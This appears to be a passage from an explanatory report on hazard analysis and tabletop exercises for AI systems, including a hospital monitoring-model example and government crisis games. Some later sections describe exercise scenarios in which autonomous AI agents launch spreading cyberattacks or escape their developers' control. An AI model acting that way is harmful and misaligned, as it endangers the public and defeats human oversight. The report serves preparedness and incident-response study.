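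Only two of these eight entries were in the hospital's FMEA table: the dismissed true page and the ward that does not start scoring. The silence after a dismissed page is probably the most serious of the other six. The nurse was right to dismiss the page at 01:00, and the software then stayed silent as designed. The FMEA team's remedy was to page the intensive-care doctor about a score that stays high. If the silence blocks every page about the patient, it blocks that one too, and the remedy fails in the case the team chose it for. The table also had no row for going back to the model after an outage.

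A good FMEA team could have found some of these entries through prompts such as "delayed" or "unintended". But an unsafe control action, unlike an FMEA failure mode, always includes its context. The analysts can't classify dismissing a page as safe or unsafe until they specify the patient's state, which forces them to ask how the nurse would know it.

The last stage is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give an unsafe command or why a safe one would have no effect. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, ask why an engineer at Google might fail to roll a faulty service back to its previous version. The engineer may see the errors and do nothing, because two teams share the duty and each expects the other to act. The alerts may go to the wrong group. The engineer may give the command without permission, and the release system may show the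 refusal on a page nobody is looking at. Or the command may arrive and still fail, because the older version needs another service that is no longer running. A hospital that relied on a rollback feature for its model would have to rule out all of these failures.

Similar scenarios could keep the ward from starting to score. The nurses may know the model is off but wait for the ward manager to decide. The screen may keep showing the last scores, so nobody knows the model is off. The doctor may phone an office that is empty at night, or the nurses may start scoring and find no charts. Each scenario suggests a requirement the hospital can test, for example that the screen must clear any score more than 30 minutes old.

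### STPA on AI systems

In July 2023, a US Air Force squadron ran its first flight test of an uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft flown by neural networks, which had learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. The squadron used STPA before the test. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) explains that the analysts treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it would cope. This approach works without a complete specification of the learned component, which is not available, because nobody has to list the ways in which the network might be wrong.

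The AI-controlled aircraft had three weaknesses. First, the remote pilot could disable the AI at any moment but had no direct sign of what it was doing, and the "autonomy mode" indicator did not always mean that the AI was flying. Second, the software that capped the AI's commands did not consider dangerous combinations or earlier commands, so a series of permitted commands could have caused a growing oscillation. Third, an automatic cut-off would disable the AI outside set limits of height and speed, but the testers could not easily change those limits, so they could test the cut-off only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. The design was already fixed when these weaknesses were found, so the team had to address some of them with test procedures.

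Bowers and Thomas also work through a case in which a person overrides the software too late. An uncrewed aircraft is about to land with little fuel. Its software measures sideways drift at altitude, treats this as a strong crosswind at the runway and aborts the landing. The remote operator could force the aircraft to land, but expects a normal landing because the software sends no crosswind figure and the operator has a ground report of acceptable wind. The operator loses time while the fuel runs down.

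Crombie (2025) applied STPA to an AI system that processes language and drew 13 control structures for it. In one of them, the developer sets the criteria for tuning the model, sees the training results, and has to reach a required false-positive rate. The hospital's diagram should have a similar loop for false pages. Somebody chose the threshold of 70, and nothing will prompt that person to change it unless they see how many pages nurses dismiss. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent working inside an AI company and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm.

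### HAZOP and fault trees

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from a deviation instead of a failure. A team follows a diagram of the process and, at each point, combines a quantity with a short list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early", "late" and "other than". In the hospital, "more" and "pages" might suggest a shift with 60 pages instead of 20. A single nurse could not answer that many, since one would arrive every 12 minutes. "Other than" and "oxygen reading" might suggest a reading from the patient in the next bed. For each deviation that could really happen, the team records causes, consequences and safeguards. HAZOP works well when something flows through known stages and has an intended value at each one, as data do between the bedside monitor and the pager. It helps less with a nurse's judgement, which has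 no intended value to deviate from.

Fault trees suit a team that already knows which event it wants to prevent and can estimate how likely each cause is. The team writes that event at the top, such as "nobody responds to a true page within an hour", and works down through its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Suppose the nurse dismisses 3 percent of true pages, the network loses another 0.5 percent, and the doctor misses one repeat page in ten. Adding the first two rates at the OR gate gives about 3.5 percent, and multiplying by a tenth at the AND gate gives 0.35 percent. The hospital has 8 true pages a day, or 2,920 a year, so about ten a year would get no response. This assumes that the nurse and the doctor fail independently. If every dismissed or lost page fell on a busy night, when the doctor misses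 four repeat pages in ten, about 41 a year would get no response.

An AND gate can also hide a shared input. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. They kept it separate from the emergency shutdown, which closes the valves automatically once the gas is concentrated enough to burn. A fault tree would show that a fire requires both a missed warning and a failed shutdown, but the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, so a bad sensor could affect both. A control structure would show this shared input as one feedback arrow splitting in two. Flehmig and colleagues recommend using STPA alongside older methods for such systems.

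### How good is the evidence?

Google first used STPA in 2020, and its published examples concern ordinary software, not AI. Mylius cites a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery, judged in hindsight, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". In Google's account, which the computing association USENIX published in 2024, engineers estimate that each analysis takes some weeks of work and report finding hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage.

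The main example in that account is a 2021 outage. A program that trims the computing resources allotted to each service received far too low a figure for one critical service. It scheduled a cut but delayed it for several weeks so that someone could override it if it was wrong. Nobody did, because no one had been notified. STPA explains this outage well, but explaining a past outage is easier than predicting one.

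The road-closure software that Klein and colleagues describe is better evidence, because the analysts worked from design documents. The software compared each new list of closures from an outside supplier with the previous list and passed only the differences to Google Maps. If a closure failed to reach the map the first time, it would appear on both lists from then on, so the software would never send it again. Drivers would see a closed road as open even though every component had done what its designers intended. The analysis took engineers 26 hours, while dealing with the flaw after launch would have taken an estimated few months.

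The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP or FMEA with criticality analysis, analysts using STPA found everything the older method had found and more, at lower cost. Kim describes two evaluations in slides on STPA for subsea equipment. In one, two people spent three months on a US missile-defence system that had already been through standard analyses, and they found so many flaws that deployment slipped by six months. In the other, analysts at the Japanese space agency found all the hazards in an uncrewed spacecraft's fault tree, along with others that came from design flaws and software errors.

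These comparisons do not show how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the people using it. In the missile-defence case, STPA was applied second, and a second team tends to find new problems whatever method it uses. The two English hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied both used FMEA, and each listed 33 failures the other missed. A fair comparison would need several teams for each method, all working on the same system, and a record of what later went wrong. The handbook comes closest, with cases in which analysts did not know an accident had occurred and only those using STPA found its cause. However, it does not give the number of cases, and its authors developed STPA.

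In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The interviews suggested that either method could give this work useful structure, but that both would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Only two of the 30 were engineers and none was reporting the results of a trial, so the study addresses whether companies would accept the methods, not whether the methods find failures.

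### Cost, skill and missing numbers

The hours in Google's examples don't include time spent learning the method. Holthaus reports that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. About half of the people who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. Mylius replies that a company can start with one serious threat and one or two people, who could learn the method in a few weeks if they already work in system safety. Few hospitals have system safety staff to spare for this work.

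Inexperienced teams can also produce something that only resembles STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) audits a US government project that had applied the method to an important information system for several years, with disappointing results. The project scored zero on 57 of 70 items from an industry standard. The engineers were talented and used the right vocabulary, but they had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviewing their work. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Thomas and Young attribute the poor results to incorrect use of the method, which is plausible, but Thomas helped to develop STPA, and if every failure is attributed to incorrect use, no result can count against the method.

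Even a trained team using STPA can examine only what is on its control structure diagram. NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) calls hazard analysis "a guided human enumeration", and in STPA the diagram guides it. If the hospital leaves out the company that maintains the model, nobody will ask what happens when that company sends a faulty update at 02:00. Bowers and Thomas advise inviting operators and technical experts as well as the test team, which makes such gaps less likely but adds to the cost of the analysis.

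STPA also produces no probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, and that analysts can trace each unsafe action to its hazards and deal with the worst first. Ranking by hazard does not help the hospital much, because most of the entries in its table lead to the same one. If it can make only one change, it has to choose between shortening the two-hour silence and making the screen clear old scores. The hospital could estimate some of the probabilities before the model goes into service by running last year's patient records through it and counting how often a patient who was well at the time of a page deteriorated within the next two hours.

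## How is a tabletop exercise on an AI system run?

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator gives staff new information about a staged failure and they say what they would do, whereas an FMEA table or a control structure records what analysts expect them to do. Most of the practical advice comes from the US exercise doctrine, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), and from the guide by Grance and colleagues. Neither deals with AI, but most of their steps need little change.

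Grance and colleagues say the exercise discussion usually lasts two to eight hours, after at least a month of planning, or three months for a large exercise. They also advise training the players in the plan beforehand. Without that training, the players spend the session learning the plan rather than testing whether it works.

### Objectives that players can fail

The Department of Homeland Security wants exercise objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional city must send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. If a hospital's objective is only to "discuss the response to a failure of the model", any discussion will meet it.

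The hospital with the patient-monitoring model might choose two objectives:

1. Within 15 minutes of the first sign that the model's data are wrong, someone with authority to switch the model off knows about it.
2. Within 10 minutes of a switch-off, all 25 ward nurses know that the model is off.

The second objective has the three parts that the department asks for in a performance target, namely a task, its size and a time limit. The time limits are matters of judgement, but the team should still set them before the exercise, because almost anything the players did can look reasonable afterwards. A third objective, that nurses score their two sickest patients within 20 minutes, would be a poor choice, because players in a discussion could only guess whether they had met it.

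### Players who hold the authority

Grance and colleagues choose players by their role in the plan. Senior staff take part when the exercise tests decisions and oversight, and operational staff when it tests procedures. The two groups should first hold separate exercises, then a joint one to test how they coordinate. For the hospital, the joint exercise matters most because one group escalates problems to the other.

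The failure in this exercise happens at 02:00, so the players should be people who work at that hour. The head of IT may have written the shutdown procedure but is at home then, and the technician on duty may never have used it. If the head of IT plays the technician, the exercise will not show how the night staff would handle the failure. The hospital therefore invites two ward nurses, the rapid-response nurse, an intensive-care doctor who takes night calls, an IT technician, the night manager (the most senior administrator on duty overnight) and a support engineer from the company that maintains the model.

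The people who plan the exercise usually do not take part as players because they know what is coming. A small hospital may not have enough staff to separate the two roles. The Department of Homeland Security allows planners to play if they are careful not to reveal what they know.

### Turning an FMEA row into an inject

Designers who start from intuition tend to stage failures that interest them and overlook their players' gaps. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, report this in exercises built on a web platform that delivers injects automatically. Starting from an FMEA table helps correct this, because a team has already debated which failures deserve attention.

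In the row for the frozen oxygen feed, the cause is that the feed froze at 01:25, and only the facilitator knows this. The effect becomes the inject, rewritten as something a person on the ward would see, so the ward nurse learns only that the bedside monitor and the model's screen disagree. Telling the nurse that "the oxygen feed has frozen" would give away the answer, because noticing a silent failure is most of the difficulty.

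The exercise also includes the row's remedy, the half-hour alarm for unchanged oxygen readings. The FMEA team had lowered the detection rating from 9 to 2 because of this alarm, which amounts to predicting that somebody will see it and act on it. The exercise can test that prediction by placing the alarm where it would appear at night.

The Department of Homeland Security recommends a timed list of events for drills and larger live exercises. Each entry gives the scenario time, the sender, the receiver, the message, the response the designers expect and the objective it serves. A list of questions can be enough for a tabletop exercise, but a timed list is useful when the objectives include time limits. A shortened version for the hospital might look like this.

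| Time | Inject | Decision it forces | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Ward nurse: a patient's bedside monitor shows 86 percent oxygen, while the model's screen shows 96 percent and a score of 38 | Treat the patient and move on, or also report the mismatch | Whether the nurse reports it, to whom, and after how many minutes |
| 02:10 | IT technician: an alarm about unchanged oxygen readings has been in the queue since 01:55, among 30 other alerts | Investigate now or leave it for the day staff | Who reads the queue at night, and whom they would tell |
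| 02:20 | Rapid-response nurse: the pager has been silent for an hour | Take the silence as good news or question it | What the nurse checks, and whether anyone has passed on the earlier signs |
| 02:30 | Everyone: the feed has been stuck since 01:25 and needs an hour's work; the on-call doctor is in the middle of an emergency procedure and cannot talk for 20 minutes | Keep the model running or switch it off, and settle who may decide | Who decided, on what authority and information, and after how long |
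| 02:45 | Night manager: the model is off, but the ward screens still show the 02:30 scores | How to tell 25 nurses, and which patients they score first | The route the message takes, when the last nurse would get it, and whether anyone has the screens cleared |
| 03:30 | IT technician: the feed works again, but three wards have not finished scoring by hand | When to switch the model on and stop hand scoring | Who approves the restart, and whether they wait for fresh readings from every patient |

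The 02:20 inject is harder than it looks because silence is only weak evidence of a fault. The nurse normally gets a page about every 36 minutes, and if pages arrive at random, about one hour in five passes without one on a normal night. A nurse who ignores the silence has therefore not been careless. The evaluator checks whether anyone connects the silence with the mismatch on the ward and the alarm in the queue.

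At 02:30 the model still responds to heart rate and breathing rate, so switching it off would lose some true pages, but leaving it on would keep showing reassuring scores for patients who are short of oxygen. The players could also leave it on and score patients by hand, but that would take every ward nurse away from other work. The inject removes the doctor because the hospital's plan relies on that one person to override the model.

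A timed list also has to allow for players who don't act as expected. If nobody has reported the mismatch by 02:15, the facilitator can have a nurse on a second ward phone about the same problem. The department calls this a contingency inject. If the players decide at 02:30 to keep the model running, the doctor can come out of the procedure and order it off, so that the exercise still tests the second objective. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers struggle most with this part. They think of the exercise as a story and forget to ask what happens if players don't take the expected action.

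The background story should be short. Grance and colleagues warn that players given a long, detailed scenario often spend their time picking it apart. A paragraph about the night shift and the model would be enough here.

### Running and recording the exercise

The facilitator explains the rules, describes the night and reads out the first inject. The facilitator should also tell players at the start that nobody will be blamed for a decision, since a nurse who expects criticism will recite the procedure. Grance and colleagues also suggest seating players away from their usual teammates, which encourages them to think for themselves.

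The hospital could run the scenario in real time from 02:00 to 02:45, then jump to 03:30. The time players spend arguing about who may switch off the model roughly matches how long the argument would take in a real incident, though people may argue for longer or shorter when a patient is in danger. The time needed to reach 25 nurses by phone is only a player's estimate, and the evaluator should mark it as one. When a player says "I would ring IT straight away", the facilitator can ask for the phone number.

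Evaluators need to know the work they are watching and to have a form that lists each objective and its tasks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *CTEP Facilitator Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells them to note the outcome of each decision, who is responsible for any solution and when that person will complete it. It also warns that evaluators who write at length miss parts of the discussion.

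Suppose the exercise goes as follows. The first ward nurse gives the patient oxygen, blames a faulty sensor clip and tells nobody. The technician explains that the day shift reads the alarm queue at 07:00. The facilitator uses the contingency inject at 02:15, and the technician starts to investigate. After the 02:30 inject, the night manager and the technician each think that the other can authorise a switch-off. The evaluator's note on that decision might read:

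*Decision: model off at 02:43. Decided by: technician, after night manager agreed. Authority: neither was sure; policy names only the on-call doctor. Information: two mismatched readings and the stuck feed; nobody mentioned that the model still reacts to heart rate. Time: 13 minutes, about 9 of them on who may decide.*

The players have missed the first objective, because at 02:15 nobody with authority to switch off the model knew of the problem. A note that said only "switched off in 13 minutes" would mislead, because the players had no authority to make that decision, even though it was defensible, and on another night the technician might refuse.

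### From the debrief to the repair

The debrief, which exercise planners call a "hotwash", comes straight after play. The facilitator asks the players what they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The facilitators and evaluators then talk among themselves, mainly to compare what happened with what the plan calls for and find the cause of any difference.

It is easy to stop looking for causes too early. The technician did not check the queue containing the alarm because the IT department reads it only by day, since every previous alert there had concerned office computers. When the FMEA team proposed the alarm, nobody asked who would be watching. Reminding technicians to check the queue is the obvious response, but it would leave these causes in place, and the technician is busy elsewhere at night.

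The Department of Homeland Security asks for an after-action report and a meeting at which the participants agree on each fix, its owner and its deadline. Somebody then tracks the fixes until they are complete and checks that they worked. In the department's example of a good fix, an imaginary city holds a seminar on who does what in a chemical spill, with planning finished in 90 days. This fix is specific and has a date, but the seminar could leave everyone as confused as before. A fix is easier to check if it includes a test. At the hospital, the medical director could have two weeks to give the night manager written authority to switch off the model. The head of IT could have a month to route the oxygen alarm to the night manager's pager, and could then send a false alarm at 02:00 to prove that it works.

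Until that test succeeds, the FMEA row should go back to its old detection rating and risk priority number, because the team had based the new ones on an alarm that nobody would have read before morning. Finding such errors is probably the most useful thing an exercise can do for an FMEA table.

A disaster-planning exercise called "Hurricane Pam" shows what can happen when the fixes stall. In July 2004, officials from about 50 federal, state, parish and voluntary organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge planning for an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. They foresaw that many residents without cars would be unable to leave. Follow-up workshops were delayed, partly for lack of money, and parts of the plan were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The Senate committee that investigated the disaster found that officials had not arranged the buses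 needed to evacuate people before the storm. The planners had correctly anticipated the flooding, although they assumed that water would flow over the levees, while in Katrina many of the floodwalls and levees gave way.

### The CISA exercise of June 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the first US federal tabletop exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Palantir, Scale AI and several smaller firms that specialise in protecting AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed.

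The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, ran the exercise, in which players worked through a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, but an official told Axios that it explored current threats and how government and companies could share information about them (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The agency has since posted the scenario on its page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

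That page also lists the objectives of the series. Players were to explore opportunities for sharing information, examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, identify areas for improvement, and assess what each side needs from the other. These objectives are hard to fail, since even a confused exercise would identify areas for improvement. They are a reasonable starting point when no agreed procedure exists, but an outsider would learn almost nothing from hearing that they were met. The event's size also suggests that it was exploratory, since each person would have had less than five minutes if everybody had spoken in turn in a single room.

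The exercise helped CISA produce a playbook on how companies and government should work together during AI security incidents. A second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators who were adding AI to their systems. This exercise may have been more demanding than the first, because players who have a draft can discover that one of its steps does not work. CISA had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 and released it in January 2025. Its page on the series gives no findings from either exercise, such as which steps the players missed or how long a warning took to reach the right company.

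Both exercises concerned the response to a security incident. Nobody used them to decide whether a particular AI system was ready for release, and a hospital should be careful about citing them as a precedent for that. When an oxygen feed freezes, unlike in an attack, the players have no adversary to look for and no security team that expects to take charge.

AI companies also hold their own exercises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists "incident readiness exercises" among the measures in Anthropic's policy. The companies have published little about the results, so outsiders usually can't learn what the staff got wrong. RAND, a US research institute, has published accounts of the exercises it runs.

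### Do tabletop exercises improve performance?

People who take part in these exercises generally like them. Between October 2024 and March 2026, Vykopal and colleagues ran 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly university students. They reported more engagement and better collaboration, based on trainee questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors. They also describe six ransomware exercises by Kävrestad and colleagues, which 90 decision-makers from various sectors found valuable but too short.

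Such answers help improve the next exercise, but they do not show that anyone would respond better to a real failure. Changes in confidence are particularly hard to interpret. If the hospital's players learn that nobody on the night shift is allowed to switch off the model, their confidence should fall, which would be a sign that the exercise worked. A rise in confidence could mean that the players learned something or that the scenario was too easy.

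Reviews of emergency training have found little better evidence. In a 2004 systematic review of how hospitals train staff for mass-casualty incidents, Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues found 21 studies that met their criteria. The studies gave some support to disaster drills as a way to familiarise staff with procedures and expose problems, but the evidence for other training methods was too weak to support a recommendation. The review is old and concerned disasters rather than software, but it covered the same kind of workplace as the hospital example.

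*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) measured what players did rather than their opinions of the exercise. The study covered 76 learners, mostly computing students, in 23 teams over five cybersecurity exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each exercise lasted roughly 90 minutes and had up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious network address. The outcome was whether a team completed each milestone.

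The researchers first asked whether teams did better when their thinking matched the task. They used a six-level scale, from remembering facts to creating something new, to grade the thinking each milestone called for and the thinking visible in the team's emails. A team scored 0 if the levels matched, 1 if they were one level apart and 2 if they were further apart. Each extra point multiplied the odds of completing the milestone by 0.65. For a team with a 70 percent chance of success, one extra point would lower that chance to about 60 percent.

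That effect is statistically clear, but the grades explained only about 4 percent of the variation in outcomes. Adding the differences between teams brought the figure to 23 percent. The scoring was also crude because a milestone with no emails received a 2, as if the team had misjudged the task, although some simple milestones did not require an email.

Borchers and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict which milestones a team would complete. They judged each model by how often it ranked a completed milestone above an uncompleted one, where guessing gives 0.5. A model given only the grades for thinking scored 0.54 on held-out test data. A model given the text of the emails and logs, plus measures of the team's activity such as response times, scored about 0.80. If the same holds for hospital staff, an evaluator who rates how thoughtful a discussion sounded will learn little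 about whether the work would get done. Notes on who contacted whom, and when, look like a better guide.

The study's predictions concern success within an exercise. It had no comparison group of untrained teams and did not follow anyone into a real incident, so it cannot show that the exercises made the students better at their work. A hospital could collect some of that evidence itself by holding the tabletop exercise with half of its wards, switching all of them to hand scoring in a supervised drill a month later, and comparing how long each half took to score its first patients.

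## What do exercises show about escalation?

In the hospital's exercise, the players spent about 9 minutes working out who was allowed to switch the model off. They lacked a usable escalation path. Such a path specifies a trigger, which is the event that obliges someone to pass a problem on, and a recipient, who must act on it, with a deputy for when the recipient is busy. It also specifies the information the recipient needs to decide and a deadline, after which the call is no longer useful.

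The hospital's plan assigned someone to receive reports but no deputy, and it didn't tell the ward nurse to phone when two oxygen readings conflicted. A suitable rule might be: "If the oxygen readings on the bedside monitor and the model's screen differ by more than 5 points, phone the night manager within 15 minutes and give the bed, both readings and the time." The rule works only if the night manager has authority to switch the model off.

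### The time budget

The deadline depends on how fast harm develops. The times needed to detect a failure, decide what to do and act on the decision must add up to less than the time to harm:

detect + decide + act < time to harm

Suppose a patient's oxygen starts to fall just as the feed freezes, and the patient will suffer lasting harm after 100 minutes without treatment. The alarm for unchanged readings takes 30 minutes to detect the freeze. Reaching the night manager takes up to 15 minutes, and the decision takes another 15. Acting on it takes 30: 10 to tell the ward nurses, 10 for each nurse to score the two sickest patients, and 10 to start treatment. The total is up to 90 minutes, which leaves at least 10 to spare.

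The players did worse than this. The feed froze at 01:25, and the model was switched off 78 minutes later, at 02:43. With another 30 minutes for action, treatment would have started after 108 minutes, which is 8 minutes too late. Agreeing in advance who could make the decision would have saved about 9 minutes, just enough to bring the total under 100. Even then, a patient whom the nurse scored last in a 40-minute round would have waited another half an hour.

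Some harm happens too quickly for a phone call, so people have to decide beforehand what the software may do without human approval. Breaking Defense reported on a US Army tabletop exercise, set in 2027, in which an adversary used AI to launch waves of cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could follow. An automated car also has to brake for a pedestrian by itself, though its operator may have time to send someone if the car is blocking a fire station.

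### Three European cabinets and a fictional model

Governments have rehearsed escalation on a much larger scale. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released a model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it, and the government could no longer contain the problem by pressuring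 one company.

The players had no agreed threshold for when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them about its risks. The developer knew the most about the model but had an obvious interest in downplaying the danger. The government also had a reason to hesitate, because acting against a company it had funded meant admitting its own failure. An escalation path with a trigger and a recipient can therefore still stall because the recipient is reluctant to acknowledge the problem.

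Shamir and colleagues had no comparison group that started with agreed thresholds, so the exercises cannot show how much time a threshold would have saved. Players who have one may still argue about whether the attacks have crossed it. The reliance on the developer also seems partly built into the scenario. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. They advise developers to write escalation protocols and train on them regularly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises.

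An escalation path is easier to write than a full response plan, since it can name the person to call about a failure that nobody foresaw. A full plan may be impossible because the failures are so varied. After a crisis simulation in Washington in April 2025, an attendee quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies, and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write.

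### Who did it, and who may act?

RAND's "Day After" exercises in the United States usually last two hours. In several of them, the players take the roles of the president's senior national security advisers and discuss a crisis, then discuss it again after it has changed, usually for the worse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 players in all. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

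The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they asked for a faster way to attribute attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

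In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but also doubted that the government had the authority or ability to do so. Private companies own and run most of these systems, many may be imported, and the players did not know how a targeted shutdown would work. In one run, they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. A hospital could have the same weakness if its pagers and its model depend on one network, because a network failure that stopped the model would also stop the pages alerting staff.

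Other "Day After" games raised related problems:

- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to attribute the campaign and choose a response in time to be useful. The report warns that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies, and recommends naming a lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions.
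- In six runs described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players had to judge an American company's claim to have built artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI often defined as matching people at every intellectual task. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, so they disagreed about the right-hand side of the time budget.
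- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants on an AI-designed virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would shorten the time to detect.
- RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games about economic disruption. It recommends emergency spending that governments authorise in advance and release when job losses pass a threshold, which would take most of the deciding out of the crisis.

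*Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* describes 26 games that RAND also ran, on loss of control. Both sets of 26 include a scenario on business and civil society, so adding the two numbers could count some games twice.

The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, 15 of them junior, and only 7 were current or former senior government principals. The scenario's designers had withheld the attacker's identity, so attribution was bound to matter. The finding about state and local officials comes from players in federal roles. According to the War on the Rocks essay *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (where "escalation" means the worsening of a conflict), small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming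 and would be unacceptable in other sciences.

The reports mostly record what players said they would need. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players attribute the attack quickly, or give them ready-made playbooks to criticise. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would give some idea of whether the things players asked for actually help.

### What a hospital, a plant or a fleet can use

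These are mainly government crisis exercises and, like CISA's, they did not test whether a particular AI system was ready for service. To learn from them, an operator has to work out which difficulties came from the structure of the problem and which were specific to governments.

The missing threshold is a problem in the hospital too. Like the European officials, the ward nurse had warning signs but no rule for when to act on them. This should be much easier to fix in a hospital. Governments would have to get many ministries to agree on what counts as a national crisis, while a hospital's medical director can set a limit for mismatched oxygen readings and change it the next month if it turns out to be wrong.

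The hospital shares only some of the cabinets' dependence on the developer. It cannot inspect the model's training, and after a faulty update it may have only the supplier's word that the problem is gone. But a nurse can check the screen against the bedside monitor in a few seconds, and the cabinets had no independent check of that kind. For faults that staff cannot see, the hospital can use procurement, as the European players wanted governments to do. Its contract could require the supplier to phone the night manager within 30 minutes of finding a fault.

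The findings on attribution carry over least. A hospital rarely has to decide whether to confront or cooperate with a foreign power, but hospitals and chemical plants do sometimes have to tell a broken sensor from an attack on the network. At a plant, a broken sensor calls for a repair, while an attack calls for cutting connections that operators may be using to watch the process. Looking for steps that make sense whatever the cause is therefore the more useful lesson. Plant operators can often bring a process to a safe state before they know why its readings are wrong, and ward nurses can score their sickest patients by hand whatever has happened to the data feed.

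Authority is simpler in one respect for an operator such as a hospital, because the hospital owns the switch. A fleet of automated cars is closer to the government case, because a police officer who needs a car moved has to go through the company that runs it.

### When should an incident go higher?

The thresholds the players lacked are hard to write. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to write them for incidents that might need several countries to respond together. They started with 27 considerations, drawn from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria arranged as a flowchart.

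An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. The assessor then checks whether it meets a condition for immediate escalation, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. If it doesn't, the assessor looks for related incidents that should count together, rates the type and severity of the harm, and asks whether the harm is spreading across borders. Finally, the assessor asks whether the harm is irreversible and whether a near miss is a warning of something worse. The outcome is escalation, an alert (information or support without a full international response), or no action.

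Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Outcome | What made it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
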